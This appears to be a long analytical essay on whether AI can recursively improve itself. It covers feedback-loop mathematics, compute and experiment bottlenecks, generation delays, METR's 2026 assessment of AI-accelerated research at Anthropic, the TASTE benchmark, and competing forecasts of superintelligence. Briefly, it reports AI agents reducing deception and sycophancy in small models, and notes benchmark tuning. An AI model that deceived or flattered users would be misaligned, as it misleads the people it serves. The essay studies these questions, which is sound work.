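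The disagreement is partly over what "self-improvement" means. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that people use the term for everything from a model revising its answer to an agent doing AI research, and it separates bounded refinement from open-ended self-improvement. Under Yampolskiy's strict definition, autoresearch doesn't qualify, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors might. In all these systems, though, a general language model works inside a narrow loop, because people have decided which code it may edit and what counts as success.

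The computer scientist Zitong Yang considers those two decisions the main obstacles, arguing in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) that AI still depends on people to choose what to improve and is not good enough at judging its own results. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, thinks that solutions to the remaining problems exist and only need refining. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. He also has a reason to be optimistic, having co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it.

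In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a position in between. He expects models to become central to their own development, but thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, with more repetition and waste as developers add agents. Falling pass-through is one source of such friction, and each of the systems described above either shows some of it or avoids it only by working on a small scale.

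The strongest reason to expect less friction in future is that a general language model can move from one part of AI development to another. Suppose development had ten parts of equal cost. A program that could improve only one part could make the whole at most 1.11 times as efficient. A model that made nine parts ten times as efficient would make the whole 5.3 times as efficient, and the tenth part would then account for more than half of the remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures. The tenth part is therefore likely to be hard to test.

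Researchers are also trying to improve the proposals themselves. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) identifies choosing what to try as a remaining bottleneck, partly because a change that helps one model may not help another. It describes training one language model to make better proposals while a second predicts their results, so that not every idea needs a real experiment. The second model stays fixed, so if it cannot recognize an unusually good idea, the first will not learn to propose it.

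## What each trial costs in computing power and time

Autoresearch tested each change in five minutes, and about one change in 35 helped. At that rate it finds an improvement roughly every three hours and can build on it in the next trial. Improving a general model takes far longer. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, and a better training method doesn't help the company's AI researchers until the next model is ready.

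The time to the next usable gain is roughly

time = (trials needed × computing power per trial) / computing power available + delay

Suppose a company needs 35 trials to find a worthwhile improvement, and each trial occupies a tenth of its research chips for a week. The trials then take three and a half weeks, and training the new model takes another 13.

| What changes | Trials | Training | Total |
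|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 weeks | 13 weeks | 16.5 weeks |
| Half as many trials | 1.75 weeks | 13 weeks | 14.75 weeks |
| Ten times as many chips for trials | 0.35 weeks | 13 weeks | 13.35 weeks |
| Training twice as fast | 3.5 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 10 weeks |

In this example, even perfect judgment about which experiments to run would save only about a fifth of the time. Companies keep experimenting while a model trains, so the next model can include many improvements at once. But the AI running those experiments stays the same until the new model is ready.

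Developers can shorten the wait by continuing to improve an existing model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go. A company also has to choose whether to use efficiency gains to finish training earlier or to train a better model. Forethought simulated a version of its model in which some of the progress goes into faster training runs, and its main conclusions still held.

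### Can thinking replace experiments?

Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

Outsiders don't know what share of total research spending goes to experiments, because the total also includes salaries and the cost of running AI researchers. Knowing the share would help them estimate how much extra computing power adds to research. A company that spends well buys more of each input until an extra dollar brings the same benefit whichever input it buys. If experiments account for 60 per cent of its spending, then 1 per cent more computing power for experiments should add about 0.6 per cent to its research effort, and 1 per cent more of everything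 else should add about 0.4 per cent.

Automation could leave each researcher with much less computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough chips to run at least two million automated researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's models. The leading companies now employ thousands of people. With a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips for experiments, each researcher would get a thousandth of the computing power.

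How much the extra researchers would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be computing power for experiments and L be research labour. A standard formula, with equal weight on each, gives research effort as

F = (½Kˢ + ½Lˢ)^(1/s)

where s is 1 minus 1/elasticity. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour when K stays fixed.

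| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, extra labour can increase research effort only up to a limit. At 0.5, it can at most double it. In that case, software progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of people would speed up, which doesn't usually happen in research. When the elasticity is above 1, acceleration requires only that r, the returns to research, is above 1. Forethought's estimates assume an elasticity of exactly 1.

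Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices to examine how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

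Computing power became much cheaper, and companies bought much more of it. For every 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. This elasticity of 2.58 means that labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

But the companies were also training much larger models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, then experiments were becoming more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without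 extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may define research differently. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

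### Fewer and smaller experiments

People who expect a fast acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose experiments more carefully, learn more from each one, and try ideas on small models first. AI companies already use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, researchers can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized experiment.

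In Whitfill and Wu's second version, though, a one-time improvement of this kind raises the ceiling a thousandfold but doesn't remove it. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller and smaller experiments.

There is some evidence that researchers could manage with less computing power. Forethought cites interviews by AI 2027, a project that forecast very rapid AI progress, in which researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40 per cent. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with a 900th of the usual computing power would still work at about 22 per cent of the usual speed. Nine hundred of them would do about 200 times as much work as one researcher today, if none of it were duplicated. With some further assumptions, AI 2027 estimated that this much extra labour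 would make software progress 21 times as fast. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold cut, and a 900-fold cut might rule out entire kinds of experiment.

### Improvements that need large models

Small experiments also mislead if an improvement works much better in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this was true of the most important improvements of the past decade. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, they trained small models with various improvements removed and measured how much more computing power the models needed.

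Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing power. Together, including the switch to the transformer, they made the small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network common in language models before 2017. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at reaching a low standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers had brought a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text brought another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they included brought only 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold.

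The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Still, the transformer's advantage grew within the range of sizes tested. The total is also well short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training data and many small improvements they did not test might account for some of the difference.

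This finding weakens the case for small experiments. A researcher who had tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement, but far less than its eventual value. Some changes might even make a small model worse and a large one better, and Autoresearch would discard such a change after five minutes. Trials that use little computing power therefore favour the kind of improvement that contributed least to past progress.

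Computing power also affects estimates of r. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on larger training runs. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger modern transformers becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size.

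Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme example of what this could mean for self-improvement. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the computing power for training, and C the resulting capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 won't increase capability further until the company gets more chips, however good its AI researchers are.

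They also suggest a more optimistic interpretation, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing computing budgets gave them little reason to look for others. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Both interpretations fit the historical record, because computing power grew throughout the period. Nobody has yet seen what a large research effort would achieve at the frontier with a fixed supply of chips.

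### Why generation time matters

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, a system could not use its gains immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord examines the effect of this delay, particularly on growth with a vertical asymptote, where ability, according to the equation, passes every finite level before a fixed date.

Suppose ability, A, grows at a rate of f(A). Gaining a small amount dA takes dA/f(A) of time, so the time needed to go from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

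t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is an asymptote if f(A) is always positive and this total is finite. For A², the p = 2 case in the earlier table of growth rates, the total is one year. For A log A, the form of logarithmic returns that outgrows every exponential, each squaring of A takes the same time. Growing without limit takes infinitely many squarings, so the total is infinite and there is no asymptote.

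In equations like these, A log A is a rare borderline case, since even A to the power 1.01 produces an asymptote. But the equations assume that each gain starts contributing to the next one instantly, while real feedback loops take time. In Ord's examples, the delay ranges from seconds for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, to months for a new way of training models, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology.

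If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so the total can't become infinite by that date, even if every generation squares the ability of the last. Strong feedback then normally produces growth that is faster than any exponential but stays finite, which would be rare without the minimum time.

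An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total still grows without limit. If the first takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, the total is two years. Ability must also grow without limit over the generations, but a constant gain of one unit per generation is enough.

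Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The total is

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

Infinitely many generations would fit into two and a half years. After the 50th, only about 19 minutes would remain, and the next generation would have to finish in less than four minutes. No company could design, train and test a new model that quickly, so a more realistic version needs a minimum time per generation. The table compares a one-month minimum with two other cases.

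| Time since the start | Generations finished if each takes six months | If each is 20% shorter, with a one-month minimum | If each is 20% shorter, with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 months | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 30 months | 5 | 13 | No limit |
| 60 months | 10 | 43 | – |

The minimum makes no difference until the tenth generation, which begins after 26 months. If each generation doubles the system's ability, a system with the minimum becomes 8,192 times as capable in 30 months, compared with 32 times if every generation takes six months. The minimum prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but ability still doubles every month after that, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. If each generation instead adds a fixed amount, ability eventually rises in a straight line.

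Ord thinks an explosion might go through similar phases. Growth would speed up as AI shortened the generation time, then settle into a steady but much faster exponential once that time stopped falling, and finally level off as the system approached other limits. An observer in the first phase couldn't tell how far the acceleration would go. Growth rates can rise by 10 percentage points a month forever without producing a vertical asymptote, so monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 wouldn't show that one was coming.

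### Gain, difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the delay with two other quantities, the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI's research ability would make later research 0.6 per cent more productive. Burtsev calls this the gain, a. Some of the benefit gets lost along the way, for example because people are slow to review the AI's work or because its results don't make it into the next model. Let χ (chi) be the share that survives. The improvement also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which makes later research less productive, say by 0.25 per cent. This is the growing difficulty, σ (sigma). The reproduction number is

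R = χa / σ

If half the benefit survives, R is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.25, or 1.2, and a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in later rounds. If slower reviews cut the surviving share to 0.4, R falls to 0.96 and the improvement's effect gradually dies away. With constant values and no delay, R is calculated the same way as r, and the 1.2 here matches Forethought's median estimate.

The delay, τ (tau), limits how fast the effect of an extra improvement can grow, because that effect can multiply by R at most once per delay. It doesn't affect whether R is above 1. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. With a delay of one month, it could double in just under four months. More chips or researchers make progress faster, but in the basic model they don't change R, because they also use up the easier discoveries faster. They also can't overcome the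 limit set by the delay.

Burtsev simulates this process with a half-year delay and a ceiling on ability. The surviving share starts at half and rises as AI improves, and research becomes much harder near the ceiling. Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. The table shows the results for different gains and the highest value of R in each case.

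| Gain | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback matters here even when R stays far below 1. With a gain of 0.5, R never exceeds 0.18, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner. When R just passes 1, the second interval shrinks from 72 years to 12. In the last row, the second interval is shorter than the delay itself, so the system reaches superintelligence using gains it had made before reaching human level.

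Nobody has measured the real gain, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of result, and these results are not forecasts. The 24-year starting point comes from expert surveys that put human-level AI around 2050, which is much later than many AI researchers now expect. In every case, R eventually falls below 1 as the remaining discoveries become harder to make. A major breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

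The model can also include several companies that learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. This fits Hanson's expectation that improvements will spread between companies, and suggests that the spread could cause an acceleration that no single company could produce.

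A general learner would probably have the greatest effect on the gain and the surviving share, because it could help with more kinds of research and could debug, test and integrate its own work without waiting for people. It might also reduce the growing difficulty by finding new approaches when the old ones ran out. A self-tuning system is weak in all three respects, but its delay may be only minutes.

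Generality would help less with the delay. A model that learned from fewer examples would take less time to train, and one that could learn while in use might not need a full retraining for every improvement. A company could also have a general model direct thousands of quick tuning runs, which would speed up any research that needs only small trials. But if an improvement's benefit appears only in a large model, someone still has to train one to measure it.

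## How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

AI companies publish little about how they do their research, so most estimates of its speed rely on public models and old data. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a partial view of eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It is the most direct measurement so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research, although readers cannot check most of it.

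### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

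METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

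The figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that gap may exist because the earlier figures for Anthropic are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably see only one jump in pace, in the spring.

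METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore comes from people and AI working together, and we still have no measurement of a self-improvement loop that runs without people.

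Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for the speed of self-improvement, but readers mostly have to rely on METR's judgment.

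The result still surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

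In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two, but described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

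On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. According to a document about Claude Mythos 5.2 dated November 9, Anthropic does not think that model has met the threshold but considers this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where the research is going, not about a single model. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the observed pace alone was already enough to meet the threshold.

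The filing is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of what has happened. Anthropic has seen the redacted data, so its expectation deserves some weight. But a factor of two is a policy threshold, and crossing it doesn't change the mathematics of feedback.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra works through the reasons in three steps.

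1. Capability grows through better algorithms and larger training runs. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
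3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. After several months of it, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast just to keep up the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is less impressive because the staff's figure is not very reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged its staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

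Lines of code can be a misleading measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One commenter on Kwa's post about this figure suggests that easier coding may just let people test more ideas, with good ones turning up about as often as before. Another gives the example of a team that used to spend half its time on work other than coding. If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the team's output. An eightfold rise in code means that the proportions have changed, so a line of code probably represents less research than it used to.

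### Why faster progress need not sustain itself

In September, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues used published data to check whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. They concluded that it could not yet do so. Their test multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

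For the first, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so returns to research, r, equal 1. The third comes from public data on models and is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To meet the condition, each extra point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

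When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. With fixed inputs, the pace stays steady only if the AI that results from each doubling makes research twice as productive. A gain of 4.5 points, each raising research productivity by about 15 per cent, roughly doubles it.

To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had no effect on research productivity at the start and used a fourfold gain, reported by Anthropic's staff in a survey, for the end. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The true return was probably lower, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and labour is only one input to research.

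At 9 per cent a point, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling takes twice as much research. With fixed staff and chips, each doubling would therefore take about a third longer than the last. Multiplying the three quantities gives a loop strength of 0.56.

A loop this weak can still make progress much faster while outside inputs keep growing. Suppose that hiring people and buying chips would double efficiency once a year without any help from AI. That doubling improves AI enough to produce another 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to a further 0.31, and so on. Once the process has settled, the total is

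1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 doublings a year

The arithmetic is the same as for the compiler that runs on its own code, but with k at 0.56 instead of 0.2. Progress runs at about 2.3 times its old speed, but it would gradually slow down if the company stopped hiring and buying chips. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace during a period when AI companies were expanding quickly, while Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if the expansion stopped. The 2.3 figure is close to METR's estimate partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out larger training runs and the time the process takes to settle.

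The two results also cover different periods. The 9 per cent is an average over a period that began when AI was of little use in research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If staff really went from a fourfold gain to a twelvefold one in about half a year, and the models gained fewer than seven or eight points in that time, the recent return was above 15 per cent. Two self-reports are not enough to establish this, but the loop could have strengthened a lot since the calibration data were collected.

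The threshold is also uncertain, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. The table shows the threshold under four published estimates, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure used above) | 1.0 | 15% |
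| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent would already be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the loop is weaker than the table suggests. The public data best support the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but one different input could change that. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted would probably help settle the question more than any other figure.

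### Work with a score and work without one

METR's factor of two applies to well-specified tasks, where AI has made its clearest research advances. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, about AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they targeted in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

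This is a stronger result than AlphaEvolve's kernel speedup because the agents had to come up with research ideas, not just faster code. But people had already identified the failures and decided how to measure them, so the agents could check whether their ideas had worked.

*TASTE*, published the same month by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests something closer to that earlier work. It measures how often a model agrees with experts about which of two safety research proposals is better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

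Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, scored below it. Models improved rapidly in other areas that year, but these results are good evidence against a large improvement in this skill. A model that agreed with the experts as often as humans do would almost never score as low as 50 per cent on 92 pairs. Scores can vary by ten points either way by chance, so the results are not good evidence of a decline.

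METR's own tests from November support the same conclusion. *Time horizon*, its best-known measure, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

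Some results are more favourable to AI's judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. A model that can see a project's code and earlier results may have more information than one that reads two proposals. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly. Factors other than automatic scoring also matter, since models that outperformed people on optimization problems still failed most of the complex debugging problems, even though one can normally check whether a bug is gone.

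Experts are also an imperfect standard, because they could be wrong about which proposals would work, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. The only sure way to find out is to carry out the proposals, but that feedback is slow and expensive, which is why judgment is hard to train.

### What the gap means for the three positions

Yudkowsky expected a system that became more intelligent to get better at AI design along with everything else. The evidence from 2026 partly supports him, because general models rather than self-tuning systems produced the acceleration. But models that improved greatly at mathematics and programming did not improve noticeably at comparing research proposals, as they should have if one general ability lay behind all their skills. A defender could reply that these models are not yet the efficient learners Yudkowsky had in mind. If so, doubling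 the pace of research at one company did not require such learners.

Hanson would expect this unevenness from a collection of separate skills. He would also expect progress to be spread across companies, which it is if the 1.4 for all developers means that Anthropic's competitors are advancing at a similar rate. His view of self-improvement has held up much worse. In 2022 he saw practically none, but METR estimates that AI now accounts for most of an acceleration that produced nearly two years of progress in one year.

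The results best fit the weaker form of the claim that skill at AI research is enough, which is that narrow capability can speed up the research before broad capability catches up. They do not show that narrow capability can do so alone, because Anthropic's researchers still supply much of the judgment. If AI could not help at all with judgment, such as choosing directions and interpreting unclear results, the twelvefold gain that the staff report would be possible only if judgment took less than about 8 per cent of their time. Either the staff are overestimating the gain, or AI is helping with judgment more than *TASTE* suggests, or judgment is a smaller part of research than most researchers think.

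Many quick trials can also make up for poor judgment, as Autoresearch showed with an agent that could test an idea in five minutes. But an agent that can do only a few large training runs has to choose them well. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so this limit will probably matter more as the easier gains run out.

### Where the forecasts part

Forecasters who expect the acceleration to compound get very short timelines. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating it would lead to superintelligence within a year, though this is not a prediction that nothing will interfere. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build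 its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

Earlier forecasts were much more cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which is training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The index has risen roughly in step with the logarithm of effective computing power, so if the doubling of its pace is real and spreads beyond Anthropic, the growth rate would already be halfway to tripling.

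The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

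Mathematics is a fair precedent in one respect. People used to think mathematical research needed the kind of taste that models lack on *TASTE*, but AI systems proved famous conjectures anyway. However, mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, and they don't have to ask whether a correct proof will still hold at a thousand times the scale. The precedent supports Patel's first prediction better than the second, because much of AI research has a score of some kind, while many other fields have no score that arrives quickly.

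Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued that AI will transform the economy gradually, gave much longer timelines in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil had given reasons for this kind of view earlier, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). He and Matthew Barnett argued there that research jobs require so many different skills that AI would automate much of the rest of the economy before it could automate research completely. Cunningham and colleagues also cite another 2025 essay he co-wrote, *How to fully automate software engineering*, to support the possibility that a shortage of good data will hold capabilities back.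 The order of events that Erdil and Barnett predicted now looks doubtful, since AI has sped up AI research well before taking over most other work. Their emphasis on many different skills has held up better and fits the evidence from *TASTE* and METR's open-ended tasks. If those skills improve only as fast as companies can collect data on each one, full automation could come many years after the pace of research first doubles.
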